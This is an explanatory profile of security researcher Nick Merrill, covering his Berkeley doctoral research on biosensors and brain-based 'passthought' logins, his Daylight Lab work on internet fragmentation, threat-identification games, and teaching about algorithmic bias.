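# Nick Merrill's Career: From Doctoral Research on Biosensing at Berkeley to Directing the Daylight Lab

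## Who is Nick Merrill, and what posts has he held?

Nick Merrill is a security researcher who took his doctorate at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2018. He has done most of his work since then at the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity (CLTC), a Berkeley research center that studies how digital security may change over the coming years, and he came to direct a research group there, the Daylight Lab. His papers run from heart-rate monitors and brain scanners to the companies that carry much of the world's web traffic. What connects them is an interest in the things that people who build or defend a technology fail to notice about it. (He is not Nicholas Merrill of the Calyx Institute, a privacy organization, though the two are easy to confuse.)

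### Why a security researcher studied social science

Merrill explained how he got into the subject on *I would nationalize Cloudflare*, a podcast that the security-testing company Synack recorded in June 2021. He said security brings together hackers, military people and career professionals from industry, each with their own blind spots, and "there are some things that maybe none of them catch." He wanted to know what those things were and why all three groups missed them.

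That way of asking comes from science and technology studies (STS), the social study of who makes science and technology and how. To show that even theories in physics have a social story behind them, Merrill gave the example of Einstein, who resisted quantum mechanics because he believed that God does not play dice. In security, this approach means studying the defenders as well as the attackers.

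His favorite example comes from Diana Freed, a colleague at Cornell, who found that many women in domestic violence shelters had been stalked or harassed through technology. The abusers were exploiting real weaknesses that the companies' security teams had missed. Merrill thinks this happened because security teams tend to picture an anonymous attacker who has never met the victim, rather than an abusive partner. Threat identification, which became a large part of his work, means working out who might cause harm through a system, how, and to whom. Freed's cases suggest that a technically excellent team can still do this badly if it starts with the wrong list of people.

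Merrill came to design research through his doctoral work on biosensing, the measurement of signals from the body, such as heart rate or brain activity, with electronic sensors. Design researchers sometimes build a working device mainly to see how people respond to it. Merrill did this with a brain-computer interface, which turns brain signals into input for a computer, and used it to study how software engineers in Silicon Valley imagined the future of such machines. In the abstract of a 2018 talk, *What do people think machines can know about the mind, even theoretically?*, he connected this work to security. He called engineers' capacity to speculate an undervalued resource in that field, and said he was adapting speculative design exercises to uncover threats that arise where technology meets social life.

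### The school and the center

Merrill did this work at Berkeley's School of Information, a graduate school that began as a school for librarians. Buckland's memoir, *The Berkeley School of Information*, recalls those early years and the pressure to change that came with computers. The school now trains data scientists and security professionals, and its doctoral students study both how technology works and how it affects society. Merrill was able to run a laboratory experiment, interview engineers and write software for the same dissertation.

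The Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity (CLTC) belongs to the same school. The William and Flora Hewlett Foundation, a California philanthropy, made the founding gift in November 2014, according to CLTC's *An Eye on the Future 2023 Annual Report*. CLTC's *2022 Annual Report* gives 2015 as the year the center was established, which may be when work began. The center funds student research, runs a clinic in which students help nonprofits defend themselves online, and holds a contest for artists to create alternatives to the image of a hacker in a hoodie.

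From early on, the center has also written scenarios, detailed stories of possible futures that people can use to test present decisions. *Cybersecurity report imagines threat scenarios* (2016), a news item, describes an early set of five, including one in which most people had lost faith that anything could protect them on the internet. Steve Weber, then the center's faculty director, stressed that the scenarios were not predictions. Merrill also imagines possible futures, but he prefers mundane ones. On the Synack podcast, he complained that people drift toward utopia or dystopia, when most futures that happen are mundane and the surprises come from how people use things.

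### From Oakland to a doctorate

By his own account, Merrill's career began as a hobby. He belonged to a community of programmers in Oakland, next to Berkeley, who applied the Unix philosophy (roughly, write small programs that each do one thing well and combine them) to Node, software that runs JavaScript outside a web browser. He gave Synack no dates, but he placed the scene before React, a popular toolkit for building web pages that Facebook released in 2013. An automated bibliography, *Nick Merrill*, also dates his first paper to 2013, so his hacking years were probably in the early 2010s or a little before. No one else's account of them is on record. This background matters mainly because when he talks about hackers, he is talking about people he knew.

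He encountered STS and design research only after starting the PhD. His reaction, as he remembered it in 2021, was that no one was applying these methods to security although the field was ripe for them. (That overstates things a little: Freed's research is social research on security too.)

Merrill received his doctorate in Information Management and Systems in the summer of 2018. John Chuang chaired his committee, and Coye Cheshire was a member. Merrill came to regret titling his dissertation *Mind-Reading and Telepathy for Beginners and Intermediates*, because people who believed they were telepathic with their dogs emailed him wanting him to prove it. The dissertation was actually about what people think machines can know about the mind, and he found that the engineers he studied shared a belief that machines can and will read it.

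By September 2018, Merrill had moved to the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity as a postdoctoral fellow, a temporary research post for recent PhDs. The biography for his talk that month at Simon Fraser University in Canada describes him as a postdoc at the center with a recent PhD from the School of Information. Speakers usually write such biographies themselves, but the center also introduced him as a post-doctoral researcher in its review of 2020.

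*Nick Merrill*, an undated profile by the consulting firm Vega Economics that presents him as an expert for hire, lists him as both a lecturer at the School of Information and a postdoctoral fellow at CLTC. CLTC still called him a postdoc in its review of 2020, so he most likely lectured sometime around 2018 to 2021. It is unclear which courses he taught.

### The Daylight Lab

The group that Merrill directed was first called the Daylight Security Research Lab. CLTC's reports on 2020, 2022 and 2023 don't give its founding date. The earliest dated mention is in *Understanding The 'Splinternet'* (Merrill, 2020), an article published on the technology site Techdirt on 13 July 2020. A note below the article lists him as the lab's director. In the article, he wrote that the lab had been working for over a year on how to measure internet fragmentation, the tendency of the internet to become different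 from country to country. That would mean the lab began in the first half of 2019 or earlier, unless the project is older than the lab's name. Merrill told Synack that the measuring began in "about maybe 2019", which is consistent with that estimate.

CLTC's review of 2020 is the best outside confirmation that the lab existed, but it did not say that Merrill ran it. The center credited "CLTC's Daylight Security Research Lab" with a set of teaching modules on bias in algorithms, which 50 Berkeley students were then using in a machine learning course. It separately credited Merrill, then a postdoc, with leading the work on fragmentation. Its 2022 report described the teaching modules and a project to map the internet without mentioning Merrill or the lab, although it named Jessica Newman as head of the AI Security Initiative and Sarah Powazek as head of public-interest cybersecurity. In 2023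 the center named Merrill only as co-author of a law article with Tejas Narechania.

None of this casts much doubt on the directorship. In August 2021 the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, had Merrill as a guest on its podcast Explain to Shane. The episode, *Understanding the 'splinternet' and online security*, introduced him as director of the Daylight Security Research Lab and linked to the lab's Berkeley website. But the lab may have been more a name for Merrill's projects than a department the center regularly included when describing itself. Merrill told Synack that an outside nonprofit, the Internet Society, which promotes an open internet, had funded part of the research on centralization. CLTC listed the society among its supporters for 2020.

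His title at the center changed too. The original notes for *Nationalize Cloudflare?*, an episode of the podcast We're In!, list him as a research fellow in mid-2021, a title that CLTC had already used for Newman. Richmond Wong, another CLTC postdoc and Merrill's co-author, had left by the time of the 2022 report, but Merrill's affiliation lasted longer. *Seeing Like a Toolkit*, a February 2022 study of 27 AI ethics toolkits by Wong, Madaio and Merrill, gives his address as CLTC. So do *Fragmentation & centralization*, his slides for the July 2023 meeting of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes the internet's technical standards.

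At some point the lab dropped "Security Research" from its name, and Merrill's description of his work also shifted away from security. In 2020 he wanted to identify the potential harms of technology and help others do so. A later World Economic Forum note, *Nick Merrill*, describes him as studying how corporate and state power "tangle in technical infrastructures like the internet". Threat identification remained part of the work, and the same note lists the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs and Meta as users of the lab's techniques.

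### Work outside the university

The evidence for this part of his career is thinner because nearly all of it comes from biographical notes. Contributors usually write these notes themselves, and several outlets may print the same one. The World Economic Forum's text and Tech Policy Press' *Nick Merrill* match almost word for word, so they count as one source. Both also credit him with an article in "Duke Law Review", when the journal was Duke Law Journal Online. The error is trivial, but it suggests that nobody checked the text closely before reprinting it.

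Both notes list him as an adviser to the Christchurch Call, a group of governments, technology companies and academics that works against terrorist and violent extremist content online. New Zealand and France launched it in 2019, after a gunman killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch and livestreamed the attack on Facebook. Neither note specifies what he advised on or when.

*Nick Merrill*, a note on the security news site Dark Reading, adds that he was a founding member of DAO DAO, a digital cooperative that makes software for running worker-owned cooperatives. The name plays on "decentralized autonomous organization", a group whose members vote and manage shared money through programs on a blockchain. This is the item on his résumé least obviously related to security, but it follows fairly naturally from his stated aim of "meaningful, binding, and inclusive popular control over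 the internet". The note also lists consulting work for the US Postal Service, congressional aides, executive branch officials and large consulting firms.

Vega Economics also lists Merrill as the founder and managing consultant of Broad Daylight, a consultancy, and describes him as experienced in developing techniques that help organizations practice cybersecurity. Although the consultancy's name resembles the Daylight Lab's, the profile lists it separately from his Berkeley posts. It does not name any clients.

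### His current post

Sources differ on Merrill's current post. The World Economic Forum's profile lists him as "Director, Daylight Lab", a title the Forum also used for him in May 2025. The profile is undated, and the website's 2026 copyright line doesn't show when the biography was written.

Scholars Strategy Network's *Nick Merrill* instead lists him as a "Non-Resident Fellow" of CLTC and does not mention the lab. The network, which connects academics with policymakers and the press, gives no date for the title either. The page lists the 2023 Duke article among his publications, so someone has updated it since then, but its newest press item is from October 2021.

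On its page for the 2021 podcast, Synack describes him as directing the lab "at the time of recording", which weakly suggests that he has since stopped. But the same sentence describes him in the present tense as a researcher at CLTC, and an editor tidying up an old episode might add the phrase without knowing anything about his job.

Merrill could hold both titles at once. Non-resident fellows typically keep a formal tie to an institution while working mainly elsewhere, and a person could direct a small lab on those terms. He could also have held the titles one after the other, in either order. No dated statement from 2026 shows which is the case. An outside body last listed him as director in May 2025, and it is unclear whether he still holds the post.

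## What did his doctoral research find about sensors and the mind?

The doctoral research that brought Merrill to a security research center was mostly about what people believe machines can know about the mind. In his dissertation, *Mind-Reading and Telepathy for Beginners and Intermediates*, he asked where those beliefs come from and how they affect the way people treat each other and build technology. The beliefs matter even when they are wrong. A heart-rate monitor only counts beats, but if someone decides from the count that the wearer is nervous or dishonest, that judgment can affect the wearer whether or not it is true.

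Merrill studied ordinary users and software engineers. He concluded that the boundary between sensing a body and sensing a mind is unstable because it depends heavily on what people believe about the body and the mind.

### Judging people by their heart rate

Merrill ran the heart-rate experiments with Coye Cheshire. In *Habits of the Heart(Rate)* (2016), they tested how people interpret another person's normal or elevated heart rate in two social situations, one of them adversarial. Participants judged the other person's mood and how trustworthy, reliable and dependable the person seemed.

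An elevated heart rate affected how participants judged the person's mood in both situations, but it didn't appear to change how much they trusted the person. A normal heart rate led to worse judgments of trust, but only in the adversarial situation. Merrill and Cheshire had expected an elevated rate to have that effect.

Merrill and Cheshire attributed this to social expectations. Perhaps people expect an opponent to be a little agitated, so a calm one seems cold or practiced. That would explain why the same heart rate was harmless in the other setting. But nobody predicted the result, and they also found that individuals reasoned about heart rates in different ways. The safer conclusion is that a heart rate has no fixed social meaning. A designer who adds a pulse display to a messaging app can't know in advance whether a calm reading will help or hurt the person wearing the sensor.

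Participants may give a stranger a low score for trust and still cooperate with that stranger, so Merrill and Cheshire (2017) studied both trust and cooperation among people interacting through a computer in *Trust Your Heart*. In his dissertation, Merrill concluded from the controlled experiments as a whole that signals as basic as heart rate affect social decisions in combination with the situation and people's existing beliefs about the body.

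### What people expect sensors to reveal

For the 2019 paper *Sensing is Believing*, Merrill and his co-authors asked people to rank heart rate sensors and other biosensors by how likely each was to reveal what a person is thinking and feeling. They surveyed 100 workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, and 100 people already taking part in a long-running study of self-tracking.

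The responses suggested that people who know little about a sensor fall back on what they believe about the body part it measures. This is a sensible way to guess, but it can go badly wrong. Someone who believes thoughts happen in the brain will naturally expect a brain sensor to pick them up, even if it detects little more than whether the wearer's eyes are closed. Merrill and his co-authors reported mismatches between what the sensors could do and what people thought the sensors could do.

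A ranking shows only how people order the sensors, though. Someone who ranks a brain scanner first might believe it reveals nearly everything, or very little but still more than the others. The surveys are therefore better evidence of how people reason than of how much they overestimate any one device.

In *From Scanning Brains to Reading Minds* (2018), Merrill and John Chuang used a working brain-computer interface, which Merrill called a "technology probe", to draw out Silicon Valley software engineers' beliefs about the mind. The engineers had quite different beliefs about what the mind is, but they agreed that machines can and will read it.

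The belief that machines will read minds may matter more than the belief that they can, because an engineer who thinks mind-reading is inevitable has less reason to ask whether anyone should build it. But the study doesn't show how common this sense of inevitability is among engineers in general. Silicon Valley is an unusual place to ask about the future of technology, and people who have just tried a brain-computer interface are probably more inclined than usual to take mind-reading seriously.

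### Logging in with a thought

While studying these beliefs, Merrill also helped build the kind of device they were about. He worked on "passthoughts" with Chuang and Max Curran, a fellow researcher in the School of Information's BioSENSE group. To log in with a passthought, a user performs a chosen mental task, such as imagining a song, while an electroencephalography (EEG) sensor records the brain's electrical activity from outside the skull. Other researchers had proposed the idea in 2005.

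Passthoughts are appealing because a single thought can serve as several security checks at once. Security specialists distinguish between something a person knows (such as a password), something a person has (such as a bank card), and something a person is (such as a fingerprint). Using more than one is safer but usually takes extra steps, which people find annoying. A passthought combines a secret, the chosen thought, with a bodily trait, the particular way that person's brain produces it. If the sensor is an earpiece molded to the person's ear, it can also serve as the thing they have.

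The earpiece also solves a practical problem, since few people want to wear electrodes on their heads in public. Curran, Yang and colleagues (2016), in *Passthoughts Authentication with Low Cost EarEEG*, considered the ear promising because people already wear earbuds and nobody nearby can see what the wearer is imagining. Their one-size-fits-all, single-electrode device was only about 80 percent accurate.

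In *One-Step, Three-Factor Passthought Authentication With Custom-Fit, In-Ear EEG* (2019), Merrill, Curran and colleagues then tried custom earpieces with three electrodes each. An audiologist at Starkey, a hearing-aid maker, made silicone molds of each participant's ears, scanned them, and 3D-printed the earpieces. All seven participants were right-handed men. Five were students, and two were researchers who had helped develop the study.

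Each man sat in a quiet room and performed nine mental tasks, ten times each, for ten seconds at a time. Some tasks, unlike relaxed breathing, involved a secret, such as imagining a song, a face, a spoken phrase or a sport of his choice. The researchers cut the recordings into half-second slices and measured how much electrical activity each contained at different frequencies. They then trained a classifier, a program that sorts examples into categories, to separate one man doing one task from everybody else, keeping a third of the slices for testing.

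The system was 99.82 percent accurate using the left ear alone. Accuracy here means 100 percent minus the average of the false acceptance rate (how often the system lets in the wrong person) and the false rejection rate (how often it turns away the right one). Merrill and colleagues calculated the figure from each man's best task. On those tasks, the system never let in the wrong person. It never rejected five of the seven men, and it rejected each of the other two about once in eighty attempts.

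That method overstates the system's accuracy, because the researchers picked the best tasks after seeing the results. Giving everyone the same kind of task is a fairer test. When all seven men imagined a sport, the system still let in no impostors, and it rejected the right man 1.8 percent of the time, which is about 99.1 percent accuracy by the same formula. Some other pairings of participant and task did much worse. When one man imagined a face, the system rejected 40 percent of his genuine attempts.

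The formula can also make a poor system sound better than it is. With just one electrode in a custom earpiece, accuracy was 90 percent, which Merrill and colleagues correctly presented as a gain over the earlier generic device's 80 percent. But nearly all the remaining error was false rejection, so the system would have rejected its rightful user almost one time in five.

### Is it the thought or the person?

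Relaxed breathing worked very well as a passthought, with a false acceptance rate of about 0.009 percent and a false rejection rate of about 0.9 percent, even though it contains no secret and everybody did the same thing. The classifier could evidently tell the men apart without relying on what they were thinking.

Merrill and colleagues tested this by changing what the classifier had to tell apart. When both the person and the task differed, the false acceptance rate was 0.0074 percent. When different people did the same task, the rate was about ten times higher. When the same person did different tasks, so that only the thought differed, it was about 34 times higher than the first rate. (The researchers wrote "one hundred times", but their figures give 34.) The false rejection rates in this comparison are hard to reconcile with the ones they listed for each task, so the order of the results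 is more reliable than the exact numbers.

So the thought added some security, but less than the body did. The system compared a new recording with examples of the same man doing the same task and checked whether they matched. It could recognize that he was imagining his song but couldn't identify the song, so it didn't read thoughts in the ordinary sense.

The participants themselves seem to have valued the wrong thing. On a seven-point scale, they rated breathing 6.75 for ease but only 2.75 for how likely they would be to use it for a real login. The most complicated task was to imagine a face, a number and a word in sequence. It scored 2.25 for ease and 4.25 for likely use, although the system made more errors of both kinds with it than with breathing. Merrill and colleagues suggested that people may prefer a task that seems more secure even when it takes more effort. This would fit the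 dissertation's theme nicely, but it rests on very few people. (All the average ratings end in exact quarters, which seven whole-number ratings can't produce, so perhaps only four of the men answered.)

### Could an impostor get in?

The researchers also tried to break into their own system. They chose the participant whose earpieces fitted other people best, gave three of the other men his earpiece and a list of his passthoughts, and had them try to log in as him. The classifiers rejected all 1,800 of their attempts, as well as 1,800 more by an outsider whose brain recordings were new to the system. The impostors found the stolen passthoughts hard to use because they lacked details. They knew which song the target had imagined, for example, but not which part of it or how he had imagined it.

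The 1,800 attempts are less impressive than they sound, because each was a half-second slice and together they come from about 15 minutes of recording. There were only four impostors, and all of them attacked the same man. The borrowed earpiece also made poor contact with their skin. At one electrode, the outsider's electrical impedance, a measure of how badly current passes, was 14 times the owner's. This poor fit is useful protection if a thief steals the earpiece, but it means the classifiers may have been responding to the fit as much as to an unfamiliar brain.

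Merrill and colleagues also argued that nobody could force a person to reveal a passthought, because nobody can describe one precisely enough for someone else to perform it. This protects against an attacker who wants to learn a passthought and use it later. It does less against one who forces the owner to log in, especially if the passthought only requires breathing.

A computer could also attack a brain-based login by forging the brain signal. In *Faking it, Making it* (2018), Piplani, Merrill and Chuang used generative adversarial networks both to fool these logins and to improve them. In such a system, one program produces fakes, another tries to tell them from real examples, and both improve by training against each other. The first program can supply forged brain signals for an attack, and the forgeries can then be used to train the login to detect them. All the impostors in the earpiece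 study were people, so the earpiece's perfect record doesn't show how it would cope with forged signals.

### Would it work next year?

The earpiece study's most serious weakness is probably that it recorded each man in only one session. Merrill and colleagues describe no step that kept slices from the same ten-second recording together, so the classifier may have been trained on one half-second and tested on the next. A person's brain signals, electrode placement and room noise all change much less in half a second than overnight.

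Fallahi, Arias-Cabarcos and Strufe (2025), in *Advancing Brainwave-Based Biometrics*, provide the best check on this. They tested brainwave login on 345 people over five years, with more than 6,000 recording sessions and three kinds of headset. The equal error rate, which is the error rate when the system is set to wrongly accept impostors and wrongly reject real users at the same rate, was 6.7 percent after one day and 14.3 percent, or about one in seven, after a year.

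Their headsets and methods were different, so their results don't prove that the Berkeley earpieces would have failed. But the average error in the earpiece study was 0.18 percent, and most of that advantage would probably disappear with more people and more days. Merrill and colleagues argued that their test was harder because the system had to distinguish between similar people. That is fair, but seven people make only 21 pairs, far too few to show how often two strangers' brain signals look the same.

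The researchers knew they hadn't built a product. The test needed conductive gel and an electrode on the forehead, and participants had to sit still. The researchers recommended testing people who were walking, exercising, or under the influence of caffeine or alcohol. Chuang told proto.life, in *When Computers Read Your Mind, You’ll Need a Great Passthought* (2017), that someone else would have to commercialize the idea. He wanted to be free to point out its problems, and said that if he had an investor, "I may be tempted to withhold."

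Merrill, Curran and Chuang had also considered whether a changing signal might be useful. According to the abstract of their 2017 paper *Is the Future of Authenticity All In Our Heads?*, reprinted by the security research archive CPS-VO, they imagined "organic passwords" that change naturally over time, and logins that reject users who aren't acting quite like themselves. When a person's brain signal changes, a stolen recording of it goes out of date, but the same change locks out the owner. A system that rejects a drunk person might prevent a regrettable bank transfer, or it might stop that person from calling a taxi. Which version of someone counts as the real user is partly a social question that better sensors won't settle.

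### Do people worry about the wrong sensors?

These studies share the argument that people overestimate what brain scanners reveal and underestimate what ordinary data reveals, such as a phone's location history. If so, people may refuse to wear a brain-sensing headset but happily share their location with dozens of apps, even though a company could learn more about their lives from the location data.

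Merrill's doctoral studies found that people judge sensors by what they already believe about the body, and that even engineers expected machines to read minds. The login system he helped build could recognize a person and match a familiar mental task, but it couldn't tell what the person was thinking about.

The evidence for the second half comes largely from other researchers. Merrill and his co-authors cited a 2015 paper by Canzian and Musolesi, *Trajectories of depression*, and a 2016 study by Liccardi, Abdul-Rahman and Chen on inferring details of people's lives from location data they had shared publicly. A map of someone's movements can show when they stopped leaving the house, but it doesn't look like a measurement of the mind, so it makes sense that people would miss the connection.

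Two hundred survey respondents are enough to show that some people hold these beliefs, but online workers and committed self-trackers don't represent the public, so the surveys can't show how common the beliefs are. The engineers came from one region with a strong technology culture. The surveys are also several years old, and people may think differently about sensors now.

Brain data can also be revealing in ways that have little to do with reading thoughts. IEEE Spectrum's *EEG Identification Can Steal Your Most Private Secrets* describes how Abdul Serwadda and Richard Matovu of Texas Tech University extracted sensitive personal information from the data of two brain-based login systems, one of them from Chuang and colleagues. Serwadda worried that users can't know what an app is reading from their brains or what its makers will do with the information. It is therefore a little too simple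 to say that people overestimate brain scanners. They may expect a headset to hear their inner voice, but the more immediate risk is that a login company learns something they never meant to share.

Technology has also moved toward what the engineers expected, so their belief that machines would one day read minds no longer looks like a simple mistake. Science News Explores' *Let's learn about mind reading* reports that brain implants and scans have recovered words, stories and music from people's heads. A photograph from Georgia Tech shows a research participant imagining that she is saying the words on a screen, while a brain-computer interface displays its prediction of those words.

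This doesn't mean the worries about ordinary headsets are justified, however. Decoding thoughts usually requires sensors on or inside the brain, and the woman in the photograph was cooperating by imagining words the researchers had given her. A stronger test would be whether a cheap headset could pick up thoughts its wearer hadn't agreed to share. Even if one could, only the first half of the argument would need correcting. Location data would be just as revealing as before, and far more people already carry a phone than wear a brain sensor.

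## How did he look for overlooked threats, and what has he said about AI?

People who fear a brain scanner but carry a phone everywhere are guarding against the wrong device. Merrill thought security teams make a similar mistake by guarding against strangers. Diana Freed's research on domestic violence, which he likes to cite, supports this view, though it suggests that expecting a stranger is only part of the problem.

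### Attackers who already have the password

*A Stalker's Paradise* (Freed, Palmer and colleagues, 2018) described how abusers use technology to monitor, threaten, impersonate and harass their partners. It was a qualitative study with 89 participants, so it is better evidence of how this abuse works than of how common it is. Many of the attacks were unsophisticated by a security researcher's standards. The attacker was often what the paper called a "UI-bound adversary" (UI stands for user interface). In *Diana Freed*, an interview from the Initiative for Digital Public Infrastructure, Freed explained that such attackers are logged in as genuine users and do their harm through the ordinary interface.

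On the Synack podcast, Merrill called these attacks "exploits". The word usually suggests a flaw in the code, but some of these attacks don't need one. If a man knows his wife's password and reads her email, the login page has worked as designed, so even skilled bug hunters could miss the threat. Expecting a skilled attacker is a separate mistake from expecting an anonymous one, and a team can easily make both.

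In *Technology facilitated abuse and the security paradox*, Hutchings traced the mistake to the idea of authorization. Computer security tries to keep out unauthorized users, but in an abusive relationship the threat is often the administrator, the person who set up the account and controls everyone else's access. A camera that protects a home from burglars also shows the administrator when his partner gets back and who is with her. Hutchings argued that the technology industry has failed to distinguish care from control. The distinction is hard to build into software because a worried husband and a controlling one may use the same features.

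Merrill also thought that vague language makes attackers harder to understand. In "Don't Call It a Hack", he urged journalists to write "cyberattack" or "data breach", and to call the people responsible criminals or spies. He told Synack that major news outlets changed their wording over time, citing coverage of the 2021 ransomware attack on Colonial Pipeline, a US fuel company. He gave no count of articles, and reporters may have changed their wording for other reasons. The word "hacker" doesn't indicate a motive, but a criminal probably wants money and a spy wants information, so the more specific terms give a defender some idea of what to protect.

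He also saw a threat in how victims of the pipeline attack reacted. Gas prices rose because people panic-bought, he said, and at some point "the panic becomes its own threat factor." Fixing the company's computers would not have stopped the panic-buying.

### From toolkits to a card game

The advice people write for one another can show what security teams overlook. In 2018 Merrill, James Pierce, Sarah Fox and Richmond Wong published *Differential Vulnerabilities and a Diversity of Tactics*, a study of cybersecurity toolkits, which are collections of tools and advice for people who want to protect themselves. The title refers to the idea that people are vulnerable in different ways and need different defenses.

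Merrill's *Security Toolkits Database*, the public list that accompanies the study, has 33 entries. Those from the US Department of Homeland Security and Facebook give general advice for everyone. Others address particular threats, including a cybersecurity guide for domestic violence survivors, several guides for people facing online harassment, and SecureDrop, which lets sources send documents to journalists anonymously. A survivor hiding from a former partner and a source hiding from an employer both need secrecy, but advice written for one could easily fail the other.

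Merrill and his colleagues also took a broad view of what counts as a toolkit. Their list includes the Low Orbit Ion Cannon, a program for flooding websites with traffic, listed as the work of 4chan and Anonymous. Most security professionals would call that a weapon. The list also includes a toolkit about vaccine misinformation, where the target is people's beliefs. The entries aren't rated, so the list is more useful for seeing who feels threatened than for choosing a defense.

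A list like this gives a company some adversaries to consider, but its staff still have to imagine what those adversaries would do. Merrill addressed this with Adversary Personas, a role-playing card game for industry teams. The game is part of the effort to bring speculative design into security that he wrote about in *Security Fictions* (2020).

Security specialists had been inventing attackers long before the game. *Attacker Lists*, an appendix to a 2014 book on threat modeling, offers lists of attackers and a full set of threat personas, invented characters who represent kinds of attacker. It calls a focus on attackers an attractive way to make threats real, but warns that many projects taking this approach have floundered. *Identifying Implicit Vulnerabilities through Personas as Goal Models* (2020) describes earlier work by Mead and colleagues on "Personae Non Gratae", personas built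 from assumptions about attackers. Mead and colleagues searched the descriptions for gaps between how a designer and an attacker see a system. The 2020 paper criticizes this method for finding threats to a system but not the weaknesses that arise when people interact with it. Role-playing might help reveal those weaknesses, because a player has to say what the attacker does.

### How the game works

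Two to ten people can play, according to UXP2's *Adversary Personas*, a summary in an online collection of design methods. To illustrate the six steps, suppose a company makes an app that controls a household's locks, cameras and heating.

1. The players write down what they want to protect. They might list the residents' safety, the camera footage, and the record of who came home when.
2. They identify their adversaries. A burglar and a distant criminal will probably come up first. Then somebody suggests a man who installed the system and has since moved out.
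3. They list what each adversary needs. The burglar needs an empty house. The former partner wants to know whether she is home and who is visiting, and he needs her not to notice that he is watching.
4. They respond to those needs. The team might propose showing every resident who has viewed the camera, which would make secret watching harder.
5. They look for resources the adversary has, including unexpected ones. He has the administrator's password and knows the answers to her security questions. Their child's tablet may still be logged in.
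6. They role-play the adversaries and map what the attackers need or want. The player acting as the former partner might turn the heating off in January, which requires no technical skill at all.

The sixth step could also expose a problem with the team's own solutions. Suppose the designers decide that any adult in the house can remove the administrator. That rule would let a woman remove an abusive partner, but it would also let an abusive partner remove her if she were the administrator. A team that thinks only about burglars would probably never discuss this problem, which is much easier to fix before the product ships than afterward.

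The game's obvious weakness is that the players supply most of the ideas. If none of them thinks of the former partner, the team may overlook him unless a card prompts them. A good test would have some teams play the game and others hold an ordinary meeting, then compare the threats each group found with those that victims report. Counting the threats would not be enough, because a team can list many unlikely attackers and still miss the common one.

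Merrill's biographical notes list a US cybersecurity agency, Meta and Taiwan's digital ministry as users of the lab's techniques, but "use" could mean that a few employees once attended a workshop or that a security team plays the game before every product launch.

AI developers now face a version of the problem the game addresses. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) concerns open-weight models, which are trained models that developers publish for others to run themselves. It argues that frameworks for evaluating AI have begun to consider who the adversaries are, but not yet systematically. MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalog of attackers' tactics, is based on past incidents. Before releasing a new kind of model, developers also have to consider people who haven't attacked anyone yet. Good records would be a better guide to these people than imagination,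 but they may not exist.

### Teaching people to find biased algorithms

Merrill applied the same concern about overlooked harms to machine learning. An algorithm that learns from past hiring decisions can learn the managers' bias against women, he told Synack, and one trained on too few Black faces may recognize Black people poorly. He called such problems "machine learning failures", and they kept him up at night because "it is nobody's job to find them." He had seen Berkeley students, including some with doctorates, go on to work on algorithms at large technology companies. They knew about bias, he said, but wouldn't know how to tell whether a particular algorithm was biased against Black people.

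"Nobody" was an exaggeration, as Merrill half acknowledged. In the same interview he praised the research community working on fairness, accountability and transparency in machine learning, and noted that many of its leading members were women of color. His complaint makes more sense if it is about ordinary engineers, who build the systems but don't learn to test them.

The MLFailures labs, teaching modules that CLTC credited to his group, were an attempt to change this. According to Clip Africa's video listing *daylight security*, the first lab covers bias in healthcare, the second bias in loan approval, and the third how to correct bias. Healthcare and loan approval are good subjects for beginners because in both, an algorithm can discriminate without anyone programming it to.

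In the best-known healthcare case, which Omar recounts in *Unabashed Bias*, researchers reported in late 2019 that an algorithm for predicting healthcare costs had a significant racial bias. It affected tens of millions of Americans. The manufacturer replied that the algorithm was accurate for its original purpose. The researchers and the manufacturer could both be right. Suppose two patients are equally sick, but one usually gets $10,000 of care a year and the other gets $6,000 because she has more trouble seeing a doctor. An algorithm can predict both bills perfectly, but if a hospital uses those predictions to decide who needs extra help, it will give the second patient lower priority. Because the predictions match the bills, a tester would find the problem only by comparing the predictions with how sick the patients are.

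Stanford HAI's *How Flawed Data Aggravates Inequality in Credit* (2021) explains that noisy data can put low-income and minority borrowers at a disadvantage when AI calculates credit risk. A lender that knows little about someone has a harder time predicting whether they will repay, so it may turn down good borrowers even if it isn't prejudiced.

Several common measures of bias can give conflicting results. *Evaluating Fairness in Binary Classification*, a tutorial that uses hospital data, covers three of them. Disparate impact compares how often each group gets the good outcome. Equalized odds compares the algorithm's error rates across groups, separately for people who should get a yes and people who should get a no. Consistency measures whether similar individuals get similar results.

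Suppose 100 people from each of two groups apply for a loan. In the first group, 80 would repay, and the algorithm approves 72 of them along with 4 of the 20 who wouldn't. In the second group, 50 would repay, and it approves 30 of them along with 10 of the 50 who wouldn't. It approves 76 people in the first group and 40 in the second, so the second group's approval rate is about 0.53 times the first's. It also treats good borrowers unequally, approving 90 percent of them in the first group and only 60 percent in the second, although it approves 20 percent of the bad borrowers in both.

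An engineer could correct the second problem by finding a way to approve 45 of the second group's 50 good borrowers. The algorithm would then satisfy equalized odds, but it would still approve only 55 people in that group against 76 in the other. Closing the rest of the gap within the second group would mean approving 21 more people, at least 16 of whom wouldn't repay. Whether the algorithm is still biased depends on which measure one thinks is fair. (A real lender has a further difficulty, because it never finds out whether the people it rejected would have repaid.)

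The tutorial compares its original model with three alternatives, including an "unaware" one and a "fairness-aware" one. Unaware models leave out a sensitive characteristic such as race. This correction, the one most people would think of first, often fails because other information, such as an applicant's neighborhood, can stand in for the missing characteristic. If the engineers also delete the characteristic from their records, they can no longer compare the groups, which makes bias harder to find.

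What Merrill asked for is harder than it sounds. Students can learn to calculate these measures in an afternoon, but deciding which one matters when allocating loans or hospital beds requires some knowledge of lending or medicine, and of the people whom mistakes would affect.

### The Terminator and the racist algorithm

Merrill told Synack that people were "well attuned" to what he called the Terminator threat model, after the films in which a military AI tries to exterminate humanity. He said they were much less attuned to the threat of a racist algorithm, or weren't putting nearly enough work into it. He also said that the future of cybersecurity is broadly the future of machine learning, and that fairness research offered the only tools available for thinking about it.

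He had a reasonable point about attention in 2021. Biased algorithms were already affecting people, and the healthcare case shows that one could affect a huge number of them before outsiders noticed. But he gave no figures for how much work went into either problem, and familiarity with a film is a poor measure of how much research is being done. Although nearly everyone has heard of killer robots, far fewer people know how to test whether an AI system will stop when told to.

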